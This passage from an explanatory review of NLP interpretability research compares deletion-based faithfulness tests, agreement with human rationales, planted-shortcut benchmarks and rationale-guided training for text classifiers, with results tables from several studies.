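| acting is superb (human rationale) | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| thin | 0.97 | −0.04 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

The two three-word highlights rank differently on the two tests. The human rationale scores better on comprehensiveness, which deletes the highlighted words, even though the classifier uses "but" more than "is". This is because "but" adds to the classifier's score only when "superb" is present, so deleting both words lowers the score no further than deleting "superb" alone. The Shapley highlight scores better on sufficiency, which keeps only the highlighted words, because keeping both "but" and "superb" preserves their joint effect.

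Comprehensiveness usually rises as a highlight gets longer. DeYoung and colleagues therefore average each measure over highlights made of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. This works well for long reviews, but in a 16-token sentence pair, 1% and 5% are both less than one token, so the results at those two levels depend on how the token count is rounded.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes two other versions of the deletion test. One measures the share of tokens that must be removed before the predicted label changes, and the other measures how often the label changes when only the top token is removed. The survey cites a finding that explanations that score best on the first measure can have the worst sufficiency. Sarpong and Commey also list completeness among the ways researchers have measured faithfulness. Methods whose scores always add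 up to the change in the classifier's output pass this test automatically. Occlusion would fail it on the toy sentence, although it ranks "superb" first, as the methods that pass do.

### Deletion scores and agreement with people

In *ERASER*, the method that agreed best with people often differed from the one that did best in the deletion tests. The table shows results for three of the datasets, with agreement measured as the area under the precision-recall curve. The classifiers combined BERT with a BiLSTM.

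| Dataset | Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| | Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| | Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| Commonsense questions | Attention | 0.606 | 0.080 | 0.217 |
| | Gradient | 0.585 | 0.124 | 0.226 |
| | LIME | 0.544 | 0.223 | 0.143 |
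| | Random | 0.594 | 0.072 | 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| | Gradient | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| | LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| | Random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On film reviews, LIME agreed with people barely more than random scores did, but deleting its top words lowered the classifier's confidence more than three times as much as deleting random words. On the commonsense questions, LIME agreed with people less than random scores did, but it had the best results in both deletion tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. On e-SNLI, it led in both tests and in agreement with people. LIME had the best results in both tests on all five datasets where the classifier used BERT.

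LIME has an advantage over gradient methods in these tests, though, because it also scores words by removing them.

Agreement with human judgment and comprehensiveness differed most on the clinical trial reports. Attention had an agreement of 0.506, against 0.014 for random scores, but its comprehensiveness was −0.002, so deleting the words it ranked highest barely changed the classifier's predictions. However, this classifier, a simpler one without BERT, had a macro F1 of only 0.429 on three labels, so it may not have relied much on any of the text.

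Atanasova and colleagues used a different deletion test in their comparison of methods. They replaced the top 10% of tokens with a mask token, then the top 20%, and so on up to 100%, and measured the classifier's macro F1 at each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. A low score is good because it means that accuracy collapsed early. These are the results for the convolutional network on tweets:

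| Method | Agreement with people (high is good) | Deletion score (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 0.815 | 35.7 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.789 | 64.7 |
| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 0.774 | 35.9 |
| Occlusion | 0.760 | 61.2 |
| LIME | 0.737 | 65.8 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 0.736 | 64.5 |
| Random scores | 0.573 | 56.5 |
| Guided backpropagation, mean | 0.501 | 44.9 |

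Shapley value sampling agreed with people slightly more than gradient times input with the L2 norm did, but it did worse than random in the deletion test. Its deletion score was 64.7, compared with 35.9 for gradient times input. Guided backpropagation with the mean agreed with people less than random scores did, but had a better deletion score than random. The plain gradient did well on both measures.

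Occlusion's poor deletion score is strange, because its top word is by definition the one whose removal lowers the model's score most. This may be because Atanasova and colleagues replaced words with zeros when calculating occlusion scores but with a mask token when testing them. They also give one random-baseline score per dataset for all three networks, although accuracy after random deletions depends on the network. The gap of almost 30 points between the two groups of methods is therefore firmer evidence than the claim that some methods did worse than random.

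When BERT classified film reviews, no method clearly beat random deletion. The best method scored 49.1, compared with 49.3 for random word scores, and a single method's results often varied by 9 points or more between training runs. Several gradient methods still agreed with people more than twice as well as random word scores did on the same reviews.

### Do the two properties conflict?

A method can do well on both kinds of test, as the plain gradient did on tweets. Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, argue that researchers could design methods to achieve both faithfulness and plausibility instead of trading one for the other. They applied six attribution methods to BERT and RoBERTa on sentences from film reviews (SST-2), requests to a voice assistant (SNIPS) and newsgroup posts on 20 topics.

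Lu and Ma used GPT-4, a large language model, to set their standard of plausibility. For the two datasets of short texts, they gave GPT-4 each text and its label, and it ranked every word by its contribution. They checked these rankings against those of one researcher on 74 to 86 texts per dataset and model. The rank correlations were 0.71 and 0.77 on SST-2, and 0.83 and 0.86 on SNIPS. One person's agreement with GPT-4 is weak evidence for calling its rankings expert explanations, especially since annotators differ in which words they mark.

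Shapley values and LIME had the best deletion scores overall, and their four highest-ranked words overlapped with GPT-4's top four by more than 60% on both datasets of short texts. But the texts averaged only 7 to 9 words, because Lu and Ma kept only those whose words the model did not split into pieces. Two random choices of four words overlap by 54% on average in a text of 7.4 words, and by 45% in one of 8.9 words. The full rankings correlated only weakly with GPT-4's. The study is therefore better evidence that good deletion scores and agreement with GPT-4 can occur together than that they usually do.

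Lu and Ma also ran GPT-4's own highlights through the deletion tests, which produced their most interesting result. The table gives the comprehensiveness on newsgroup posts with BERT.

| Source of the ranking | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.887 |
| LIME | 0.688 |
| GPT-4 | 0.585 |
| Attention weights | 0.435 |
| Gradient × input | 0.268 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.216 |
| Attention rollout | 0.133 |

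GPT-4 had no access to the classifier, yet its highlights had better average deletion scores than those of four methods that did. This is good evidence that BERT responded to many of the words that GPT-4 picked as relevant to the topic. But a good average score does not show that a method can detect what a particular classifier relies on, because GPT-4's highlights for the same text and label would not adapt to a classifier that relied on something else.

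Unlike a comparison with human rationales, a deletion test can still expose such highlights in individual texts. In the earlier example, a word list highlights "superb" whatever the classifier uses. Deleting "superb" would barely change the classifier's output on the 200 texts where the classifier uses something else. A developer would have to look at the scores of individual texts to see this, because good results on the other 800 would dominate the average.

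### Texts unlike the training data

Deletion tests, like the attribution methods that remove words, run the classifier on incomplete texts. Its confidence could therefore drop because the input is strange, or "out-of-distribution", rather than because the missing words mattered. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* raises this problem for sufficiency in particular, since that test usually removes most of the text. The opposite error is also possible. Atanasova and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Feng and colleagues that models can stay confident when only a few words remain, even if those words look like nonsense to people.

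In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) show that unfamiliar text can distort the scores. They trained BERT on one set of reviews and tested five attribution methods on that set and two others. They expected the explanations to be less faithful on the other sets, but the deletion scores often improved. For a model trained on reviews from Yelp, a site for rating local businesses, DeepLIFT's comprehensiveness rose from 0.16 on Yelp reviews to 0.21 on SST and 0.23 on IMDB. Random scores rose too, from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19. DeepLIFT's lead over random was 0.04 each time, so its scores rose because the model was more sensitive to deleted words on the unfamiliar reviews, not because the explanations had improved.

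Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend always reporting a random baseline and trusting a method only as far as it beats that baseline. Some methods do not beat it. When a model trained on musical instrument reviews was tested on grocery reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.27 for random scores, 0.25 for DeepLIFT and 0.22 for attention. Attention weights multiplied by their gradients reached 0.51, and this method beat random scores in every combination of training and test data.

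A fair baseline has to delete as many tokens as the methods do. Sun compares methods that highlight single tokens with ones that highlight pairs of tokens or whole phrases. Phrases contain more tokens, so deleting the same number of highlights would favour the phrase methods. Sun therefore counts the tokens in the top phrases and deletes that many for each of the other methods. The random baseline deletes the same number on average.

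Another fix is to retrain the classifier on texts with words missing, so that such texts are no longer unfamiliar to it. But the retrained classifier is a different model. It may learn to use "brilliant" after losing "superb", in which case its accuracy is weak evidence of whether the original model relied on "superb". Researchers also have to retrain the classifier for every attribution method and every deletion level.

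Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, avoid removing whole words. Their "soft" tests erase part of each word's embedding, depending on its attribution score. If aᵢ is the score of word i on a scale from 0 to 1, each number in its embedding survives with probability

q = aᵢ for soft sufficiency,

q = 1 − aᵢ for soft comprehensiveness,

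and otherwise becomes 0. With a score of 0.6 and an embedding of 768 numbers, "superb" would keep about 461 of them in the sufficiency test and about 307 in the comprehensiveness test. Every word stays in the sentence in some form, and the tests take the sizes of the scores into account as well as their order. There is no need to choose how many words to delete.

Zhao and Aletras compared the soft and hard versions using diagnosticity, a measure Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022. Diagnosticity is the share of cases in which a test rates a real attribution method above random scores for the same text. The measure relies on the assumption that real methods are usually more faithful than random ones. The averages cover five methods and four datasets.

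| Test | Hard version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The soft tests improve on the hard tests, but picking at random would favor the real method half the time. The hard tests favored it less often than that, and soft comprehensiveness favored it only slightly more often. Ties may explain part of this. Zhao and Aletras count a drop in probability below zero as zero, so two highlights can get identical scores, and a tie doesn't count in favor of the real method. On single sentences from film reviews, even the soft tests favored the real method in only 43% and 47% of cases.

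The soft tests also introduce a new problem because their results depend on how researchers scale the attribution scores. A method that gave every word a score near 1 would do very well on the sufficiency test without identifying which words matter, because the text would stay almost intact. The choice of test also affects which methods look good. DeepLIFT beat random scores in 56% of cases under soft comprehensiveness, the highest share of the five methods, but in only 37% under the hard version, the second lowest.

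Researchers still use the hard tests, sometimes alongside the soft ones, as in *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025). *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which studies the effects of removing attention layers from large language models, uses hard comprehensiveness and sufficiency with LIME and Kernel SHAP. It uses those two methods partly because they tend to do well in faithfulness tests. That is a good reason only if the tests are sound, since both methods, like the tests, rely on removing words.

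### Networks that have learned nothing

An attribution method should find no trace of the task in an untrained network. Yet much of the method's agreement with people can exist before training. For gradient attributions on Atanasova and colleagues' e-SNLI BiLSTM, agreement rose only from 0.41 before training to 0.50 after.

The gain from training varies widely. On the same dataset, training the convolutional network raised the plain gradient's agreement from 0.34 to 0.60. Training the BiLSTM raised the agreement of gradient times input with the mean only from 0.35 to 0.36, so that score reflects almost nothing the network learned. On tweets, training lowered this method's agreement from 0.60 to 0.57.

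Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for biases that could produce such results. They created 20-token texts, for example random sequences of full stops and commas, and labelled each text at random. They then trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on 8,000 of these texts, repeating the training ten times with different random seeds. No position or token carried any information about the label, and the models did no better than chance. If neither the attribution method nor the model was biased, the method's top-ranked token should have appeared in each of the 20 positions about equally often.

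For every combination of model, method and dataset, the top tokens were unevenly distributed in a way that chance could not explain. With ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first token of the text. Integrated gradients was more balanced over positions but favoured full stops over commas. BERT's position biases were mostly towards the end of the text.

A preference for the first position may come from the model rather than the attribution method, since even a model trained on random labels may actually be more sensitive to the start of a text. To separate these sources, Kamp and colleagues compared methods on the same trained models, reasoning that a bias in the model should appear in the results of every method. The results differed, so at least some methods added a bias of their own. The method that differed most from the others was also the most biased, both on the artificial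 texts and on real sentences about cause and effect. Agreement among the other methods wouldn't prove them right, however, because they could share a bias.

A bias towards certain token positions can by itself raise a method's plausibility score, for instance if the method favours late tokens and annotators often mark the end of a sentence.

### Planting a shortcut

Random labels show what a method highlights when there is nothing to find. Bastings and colleagues instead gave the model something specific to rely on. Their procedure has six steps:

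1. Choose the kind of shortcut that a developer might want to find. The simplest is a single invented token for each label, for instance "zib" for negative and "zab" for positive.
2. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert one of the tokens at a random place and set the label to match. "The plot is thin but zib the acting is superb" becomes a negative example. Add these copies to the original training data, and make a separate test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
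3. Train one model on the original data and another of the same design on the mixed data. Both should do about equally well on the original test texts.
4. Check that the model trained on mixed data relies on the shortcut.
5. Apply the attribution methods to that model.
6. Count how often the planted tokens are at the top of the ranking.

The fourth step replaces human judgment. The models trained on mixed data classified at least 99.7% of the shortcut texts correctly. Those trained on the original data classified 50% correctly, which is chance, so no other words in these texts could reveal the label. Adding the planted copies made the training data 20% larger and lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

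Bastings and colleagues also planted shortcuts made of two tokens. In the "token in context" version, "zib" indicates a negative label only if another invented token also appears in the text. In the "ordered pair" version, both label tokens are present, and the first one determines the label. For both versions, they also put single planted tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the model couldn't rely on one token alone.

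The table shows the percentage of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top on SST-2. For a two-token shortcut, only the top two places count.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | BiLSTM, one token | BiLSTM, token in context | BiLSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 99 | 99 | 100 | 95 | 50 | 51 |
| Gradient, mean | 41 | 44 | 42 | 28 | 23 | 28 |
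| Gradient × input | 29 | 58 | 31 | 100 | 76 | 92 |
| Integrated gradients | 71 | 58 | 71 | 100 | 87 | 71 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked texts | 98 | 88 | 77 | 100 | 84 | 85 |

These figures for the gradient mean and integrated gradients use the raw score rather than the probability. The baseline for integrated gradients is the mask token for BERT and the unknown-word token for the BiLSTM.

For BERT, the gradient norm was almost perfect, while gradient times input missed the single planted token 71% of the time. For the BiLSTM, gradient times input always found the single token and was much better than the gradient norm on two-token shortcuts. A developer therefore can't assume that the best method for one network will work on another. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because BERT has residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged.

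Gradient times input was among the best methods for BERT in Atanasova and colleagues' experiments, both in agreement with people and in the deletion test. Their successful version takes the L2 norm of the products of gradient and embedding, while Bastings and colleagues sum the products, so positive and negative ones can cancel. Both studies therefore favour norms for BERT. Bastings and colleagues also think that *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* found single planted tokens in SST-2 only 12% to 13% of the time because it used the mean.

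LIME did far better on these tests than its agreement with people would suggest. On IMDB reviews with BERT, it found a single planted token 91% of the time with 100 masked texts and 99% with 3,000. For ordered pairs, the same increase in masked texts raised its score from 44% to 71%. Using too few masked texts can therefore explain some, but not necessarily all, of LIME's poor results on long reviews.

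A score of about 50% for two planted tokens usually means that the method found one of them. Bastings and colleagues therefore also measured how far down the ranking a reader would have to go to find both. On Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, the BiLSTM's gradient norm and gradient mean scored similarly on ordered pairs, at 56% and 60%. Finding both tokens took the top 13 places on average with the norm and the top 21 with the mean, so a short highlight would have missed the second token either way.

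The right answer is less certain with two tokens. In the ordered pair, a model could score 100% on the shortcut texts by using only whichever planted token comes first, and a faithful method would then deserve a perfect score for finding that token alone. The single tokens in ordinary texts make this less likely, but the accuracy checks don't rule it out. Still, gradient times input ranked 92% of the paired tokens at the top for the BiLSTM, which suggests that the network responded to both.

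Planted shortcuts also help to estimate b, the share of texts on which a method's highlight looks plausible although the classifier uses something else. People would never mark a planted token such as "zib" as a reason for disliking a film. For one-word highlights on BERT with a single planted token, b can be at most 1% for the gradient norm, because 99% of its highlights fall on the planted token. For gradient times input, b could be as high as 71%, depending on how many of its wrong highlights fall on words like "superb". Those wrong highlights would raise the method's score in a comparison with human rationales.

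### From planted cues to natural ones

Few real shortcuts determine the label every time. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted weaker and more natural cues in IMDB reviews. In a small part of the training data, they replaced other actors' names with one chosen actor's name in positive reviews and another's in negative reviews. They then trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to classify short extracts.

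When the planted names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, about 72 texts, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original actor to 54% with the "negative" actor. Accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the "positive" actor. When the names appeared in 1% of the training data, the model misclassified nearly every review that contained the wrong actor. Accuracy fell by four points even when a name appeared in 0.1% of the data and went with its usual label only 80% of the time.

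A planted name that changes only some predictions can't be the right top word in every review, so Eshuijs and colleagues put the planted name and a random name into the same reviews. They then tested whether an attribution method scored the planted name clearly higher than the random one. The random name also controls for methods that highlight any name because names are unusual words. LIME separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients did. A new method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), ranked them about as well as LIME and produced a wider gap between their scores.

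HTA looks for attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that move information between tokens, whose output pushes the model towards a label. It then traces that push back to the tokens the heads attend to. The wrong actor reduced accuracy by about 30 points on average, but by only 6 when the heads HTA identified were switched off. This is good evidence that the model used those heads to process the names. HTA needs one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME. But it can credit the wrong word when the model has gathered information about a whole sentence at its final full stop. Only the researchers who introduced HTA have tested it on these names.

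A method that finds a planted name or token may still score ordinary words wrongly. "Zib" has no meaning apart from its label, but a review can contain "superb" along with several of its many near-synonyms. Dozens of words may each contribute a little to a normal prediction, and the planted test doesn't check whether a method ranks them correctly. Bastings and colleagues tested only English texts with two labels, and they warn that larger or deeper models could give different results.

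In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, classifiers are known to exploit a natural shortcut, the number of words that the two sentences share. No single word carries this cue, so even a faithful highlight might not let a reader recognise it.

*UNMASK* looks for natural cues by having a language model propose surface patterns, each written as a small program that checks whether a text contains the pattern. Statistical tests then select the patterns that are associated with a label. Another language model rewrites texts to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and *UNMASK* measures how the classifier's prediction changes. The rewritten texts are complete sentences, which reduces the problem of unfamiliar input, but a rewrite may change more than the pattern.

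On MNLI, this procedure confirmed that BERT relied on 9 of 10 patterns and RoBERTa on 6. RoBERTa ignored patterns associated with contradiction that BERT exploited, even though both models had the same training data. A strong association in the data is therefore not enough to determine what a highlight should contain. For example, "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction in MNLI, but only a test on the model can show whether the model uses it.

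For sentiment, *UNMASK* found no pattern that met its criteria for reliance. Natural cues with a known effect are therefore hard to find on the task that researchers most often use to compare highlights with human rationales. Ratings such as "7/10" are one candidate, but they decide only some predictions, so a researcher would have to test each review before counting a highlight on the rating as right or wrong.

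## What happens when models learn to give reasons that people accept?

The attribution methods compared so far had no access to human rationales, so any match with those rationales had to come from the classifier, the method or chance. Developers can also train a model to match human rationales. They hope that a classifier trained to focus on "acting is superb" will make fewer mistakes, rely less on shortcuts such as "7/10" and show readers a reason they accept. Large language models can often give such reasons without this extra training, because a user can ask which words led to an answer.

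### Pulling attention towards the marked words

Training adjusts a network's parameters to make a number called the loss as small as possible. For an ordinary classifier, the loss measures how badly it predicts the labels. Training on rationales adds a second term:

L = L_task(y, ŷ) + α · L_attention(a, â).

Here y is the correct label and ŷ is the prediction. The human rationale a has a 1 for each word the annotator marked and a 0 for every other word, and â contains the model's attention weights. α sets how much agreement with the annotator counts relative to getting the label right. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* gives both terms equal weight and uses cross-entropy to measure the distance between a and â. SRA, the method from *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, uses the mean squared difference.

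Suppose a model puts 0.5 of its attention on "superb", 0.3 on "but" and 0.2 on "acting" in the toy sentence, and the annotator marked "acting is superb". The mean squared difference over the nine words is 0.22. If the 0.3 moves from "but" to the marked "is", the difference falls to 0.15. Training the model to reduce this difference therefore pushes attention away from "but", even if "but" helps the classifier. The model needs rationales only during training.

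A shift in attention doesn't guarantee that the model has stopped using "but". *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* applies the extra term only to the last layer. Earlier layers have already mixed information between words, so when the network attends to "superb", it can also pick up information from "but".

### Uneven gains in accuracy

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* tested whether the extra term improves classification. It trained four small transformers on 14 tasks from six datasets, three times each, with and without rationales. With rationales, average F1 rose on 6 of the tasks for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo. The gain was consistent across training runs on only 5 of those tasks for BERT, 3 for Pythia, 2 for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo, or 10 of the 56 combinations of model and task.

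The largest benefit the paper highlights came when BERT had to recognise arguments about topics absent from its training data. Rationales raised its F1 by 14% on unfamiliar topics, compared with 1% on familiar ones. A developer would hope for this result, since an argument classifier that relies on topic-specific vocabulary should fail on new topics. But Pythia and GPT-Neo, which read text only from left to right, did not benefit in either setting.

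The study found no reliable link between a rationale's sufficiency, or how well it preserves a model's prediction on its own, and the gain from training on it. On *HateXplain*, models mostly gained more from rationales that included every word marked by at least one annotator than from those limited to words that all annotators had marked.

A model may gain no accuracy from the rationales because it already used the marked words. It may also lose accuracy because the rationales steer it away from a shortcut that works on the test set too. The classifier would then be better despite its lower score, but only a test set without the shortcut could show this.

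In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared the value of rationales with that of more labelled texts. Their classifiers read pathology reports and chose among 69 sites where a cancer could have started. Specialists had marked passages averaging 14 words in reports averaging almost 600. In preliminary experiments, adding each passage to the training data as a separate short text worked better than using the marks to guide attention, so they used that approach. The table shows the results for the simpler of their two models.

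| Training texts | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 0.885 | 0.567 |
| The same reports and 96,679 rationales | 0.888 | 0.571 |
| The same reports and 96,679 further reports | 0.903 | 0.611 |
| Rationales only | 0.801 | 0.437 |
| Reports with the rationales removed | 0.881 | 0.553 |

Adding reports helped this model much more than adding the same number of rationales. A second model, with an added attention mechanism for phrases, gained more from the rationales. They raised its macro F1 from 0.597 to 0.617, but adding reports still did slightly better, at 0.625. Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more reports when accuracy is the main goal. However, they compared equal numbers of training examples, not equal working hours, and marking a passage in a report that a specialist is already reading may take less time than labelling a new one.

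Small numbers of rationales had erratic effects. For thyroid cancer, adding 100 rationales raised the simpler model's F1 from 0 to 0.226, but adding 1,000 raised it only to 0.089. For stomach cancer, adding 1,000 lowered F1 from 0.789 to 0.766.

The last row of the table matters most for plausibility. Removing everything the specialists had marked lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Rationales alone also did worst in Zaidan and colleagues' similar comparison on film reviews. The marked passages justify the diagnosis to a doctor, but a classifier can learn nearly as much without them.

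Metzner and colleagues also checked whether the second model's most attended words fell within the specialists' marks. Training on both reports and rationales gave the highest overlap. Training on further reports gave a similar overlap for one of the model's two attention mechanisms and a lower one for the other. When the marked passages were removed from the training reports, the model's most attended words still overlapped with those passages at test time about as much as when it was trained on the full reports. Attention to the passages therefore doesn't show that the model had learned from them.

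### Better overlap on hate speech

Training on rationales can change the highlights much more than it changes accuracy. *Disagreeing Rationales* compared three methods on *HateXplain*, using attention weights as the explanation. The baseline is Mathew and colleagues' method, which already trains attention towards the average of the annotators' marks. Masked rationale prediction (MRP) first trains the model to fill in hidden parts of the rationales, then trains it on the labels. SRA trains the model on labels and rationales together. The last row shows SRA with randomly sampled words in place of the majority's rationales.

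| Training method | Accuracy | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.698 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| MRP | 0.704 | 0.504 | 0.479 | 0.067 |
| SRA | 0.696 | 0.651 | 0.417 | About 0 |
| SRA, random words | 0.659 | 0.635 | 0.380 | About 0 |

SRA raised token F1, which measures agreement with people, from 0.411 to 0.651 with almost no change in accuracy. Sufficiency also improved, so the highlighted words alone now preserved the classifier's confidence. But comprehensiveness stayed near 0.42, so deleting the highlighted words hurt the prediction no more than before, possibly because the remaining words still supported the label.

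Each row also describes a different classifier, and the comparison doesn't include random highlights, which would show how strongly each classifier reacts to missing text. The study used one random seed, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

The soft deletion tests, which erase parts of each word's embedding, favour MRP over SRA. On *HateXplain*, soft comprehensiveness was 0.652 for MRP and 0.442 for SRA, and soft sufficiency was 0.145 for MRP and 0.283 for SRA. SRA's highlights agreed better with people's, but whether they were also more faithful depends on the test.

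The result for random words is puzzling if the sampling ignored the annotators' marks, because the model would then have reached nearly the same token F1 without learning which words people consider hateful. Most of SRA's advantage over the baseline would come from something else about the training, such as how sharply it concentrates attention. The result is much less surprising if the words came only from those that some annotator had marked. Real rationales clearly mattered on the Brazilian dataset HateBRXplain, where token F1 was 0.745 with them and 0.535 with random words.

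The form of the training rationales also determines which words a model highlights as reasons. *Disagreeing Rationales* shows what two SRA models highlighted in the post attacking supporters of immigration, which the annotators had disagreed on. The model trained on majority rationales highlighted exactly the six words in the majority rationale and predicted "hateful". The model trained on graded marks and labels highlighted all nine words that any annotator had marked, including "idiot", and predicted "offensive". Each set of highlights would score perfectly against one way of merging the annotators' marks and lower against the other.

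### Training for accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness together

A developer can also train a separate network to produce the highlights. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, combine a classifier with such a network, which they call a rationale extractor. (They are not the Chan and colleagues who introduced diagnosticity.) The full loss is

L = L_task + α_c · L_comp + α_s · L_suff + α_p · L_plaus.

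The plausibility term treats highlighting as another classification task, in which the extractor predicts for each word whether a person marked it. The two faithfulness terms are based on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. For comprehensiveness, the penalty is

L_comp = max(−m, C(x) − C(x without r)) + m,

where r is the highlight, m is a margin set in advance, and C is the classifier's error on a text, measured as minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. The penalty is zero once deleting the highlight raises the error by at least m.

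For the toy classifier, deleting "acting is superb" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.93 to 0.31 and raises the error by 1.1. This exceeds the margin of 1, so the highlight has no penalty. Deleting "thin" makes the classifier slightly more confident, so highlighting "thin" has a penalty of 1.04. The margin resembles the one in Zaidan and colleagues' training method.

When the extractor and classifier are separate networks, the extractor learns only from the plausibility term, because gradients can't pass through the all-or-nothing step of picking the top words. The faithfulness terms instead train the classifier to fit the extractor's explanations.

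Training a classifier to depend on the words that an extractor picks can be a legitimate way to get a faithful highlight, if the classifier does come to depend on them. But this method can't show what an existing classifier relies on, because it produces a different one.

Chan and colleagues tested many combinations on five datasets with BigBird, a transformer that reads up to 4,096 tokens, enough for full film reviews. The table shows three of these combinations on SST and on Zaidan's film reviews. Agreement with people is measured by the area under the precision-recall curve.

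| Dataset | Source of the highlights | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy or F1 of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 93.8 |
| | Extractor, plausibility only | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 94.9 |
| | Extractor, joint training | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 93.8 |
| Film reviews | Integrated gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 95.3 |
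| | Extractor, plausibility only | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 95.8 |
| | Extractor, joint training | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 94.3 |

The extractor trained only for plausibility is a real example of something like the imaginary word list that highlights "superb" without running the classifier. It learns from the annotators' marks, while the classifier learns separately from the labels. On film reviews, it agreed almost perfectly with people, but deleting the words it highlighted barely affected the classifier. On SST, it did about as well as integrated gradients in both deletion tests, probably because the sentences are short, so the classifier has few words to rely on and people mark many of them.

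Such plausibility is also cheap. On SST, agreement remained high when only 0.5% of the training sentences had rationales.

Joint training left the extractor's agreement with people almost unchanged and raised comprehensiveness on film reviews from 0.02 to 0.28. But the standard deviation across the three runs was 0.22, so the classifier may have learned to depend on the highlighted words in some runs and hardly at all in others.

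The deletion scores also lose some of their meaning once a model has trained for them. In another experiment on SST, Chan and colleagues trained classifiers to depend on highlights from four fixed sources:

| Source of the highlights during training | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.171 | 0.327 |
| Human rationales | 0.232 | 0.249 |
| The words that people did not mark | 0.242 | 0.357 |
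| Integrated gradients | 0.292 | 0.171 |

Even random highlights reached a comprehensiveness of 0.171, higher than integrated gradients achieved on an ordinary classifier. The training may have made the classifier lose confidence whenever words are missing, no matter which ones. The poor sufficiency score for random highlights fits this explanation, since that test also removes many words. A fair test of a jointly trained model should therefore include the same model's scores when random words are deleted, or use a measure that was not part of the training.

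Chan and colleagues rank methods by the average of their faithfulness, plausibility and classification performance, with each measure rescaled so that the worst method in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. On film reviews, the extractor trained only for plausibility gets 0.02 for faithfulness but 0.67 overall, higher than every method that had no access to human rationales, including integrated gradients at 0.44. A composite score like this gives high scores to highlights that reveal nothing about the classifier, as long as they look right and the classifier is accurate.

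### When readers try to use the highlights

Chan and colleagues also tested their highlights on five annotators, who saw 50 sentences from SST with as many words highlighted as in the human rationale and guessed which label the model had predicted. The annotators also rated how well the highlight fitted the prediction on a five-point scale. For sentences with human rationales or no highlights, a guess counted as correct if it matched the official label.

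| Highlights | Agreement with marked words | Correct guesses | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.0% | – |
| Human rationales | 1 | 81.2% | 4.00 |
| UNIREX extractor, joint training | 0.86 | 83.6% | 3.96 |
| A2R with rationale training | 0.86 | 41.2% | 2.97 |

A2R has a selector that picks out words and a predictor that classifies from those words. Its highlights agreed with the marked words as well as UNIREX's did, but readers guessed its predictions less often than chance. Chan and colleagues attribute this to A2R often predicting the wrong label while highlighting words that supported the right one. But A2R classified 81% of the test sentences correctly, so readers who simply recognised the true sentiment would have matched its predictions about 81% of the time. The explanation is therefore incomplete unless the 50 sentences were unusually hard for A2R.

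The most useful figure for judging such studies is people's accuracy without highlights. Here, they recognised the sentiment 92% of the time. If the UNIREX classifier is right 94% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the readers' mistakes, readers who ignored the highlights would match its predictions 87% of the time. Readers who were shown highlights matched its predictions 83.6% of the time. The study is small and its annotators agreed only weakly with each other, but it offers no evidence that plausible highlights helped people predict the model.

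A study in which people guess a sentiment classifier's answers would be more informative if it used texts on which the model's answer differs from the one a reader would expect. If a highlight helps readers predict those answers, it must carry information that the text alone doesn't.

### What overlap is worth after training

When a method has no access to human rationales, a plausible highlight can be some evidence that the classifier used the marked words. Highlights from an extractor that only imitates annotators don't provide this evidence, because they would look just as plausible whatever words the classifier used.

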